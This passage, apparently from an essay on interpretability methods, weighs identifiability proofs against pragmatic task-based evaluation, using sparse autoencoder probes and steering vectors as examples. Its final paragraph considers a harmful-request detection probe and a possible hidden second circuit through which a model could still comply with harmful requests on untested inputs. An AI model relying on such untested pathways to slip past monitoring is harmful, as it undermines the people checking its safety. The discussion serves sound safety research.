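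The lack of a section on assumptions is weak evidence by itself, since authors can state them anywhere in a paper. Mistaking a good score for a unique answer is a more serious problem, and the untrained Pythia models illustrate an extreme case. Lin and Liu propose that authors say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy for identifying the cause, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. For DAS, the list would include the permitted maps and the evidence for restricting the search to them.

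### The pragmatic view

Not everyone thinks interpretability needs this apparatus. Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should choose tasks on which success would help with a larger goal, and judge methods by their results on those tasks. Joshi and colleagues describe this approach as partly a response to internal measures, such as how well a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations, that give little evidence about what a model has learned. Some methods have succeeded without any proof that they found a unique set of variables. Concepts extracted from a chess program have improved the play of grandmasters, and steering vectors can make models refuse requests.

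Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is evidence about the larger goal only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail at the goal. For example, probes trained on sparse autoencoder features fail when the data change, and they argue that an analysis of identifiability could have predicted this. If sentiment and topic always change together in the training data, no method can determine from those data alone which one a feature represents, and a researcher can know this before deploying the probe.

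A pragmatist can answer that the analysis only moves the uncertainty to its assumptions about the data. Identifiability is guaranteed if those assumptions are true, and for a large language model, someone has to check them by experiment. Testing the probe on texts where topic doesn't predict sentiment would reveal the same weakness without a theorem. The theory may still help by suggesting which texts to try, so the two sides disagree more about what to do first than about experiments.

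Whether test results or a proof is the better guide depends on the claim. If a company wants a probe that flags harmful requests, the probe's error rate on varied and deliberately difficult requests is more useful than a proof about its features. But if the company wants to conclude that disabling one circuit leaves the model no other way to comply with harmful requests, a good score on the same requests is not enough, because a second circuit might become active only on requests that nobody tried.
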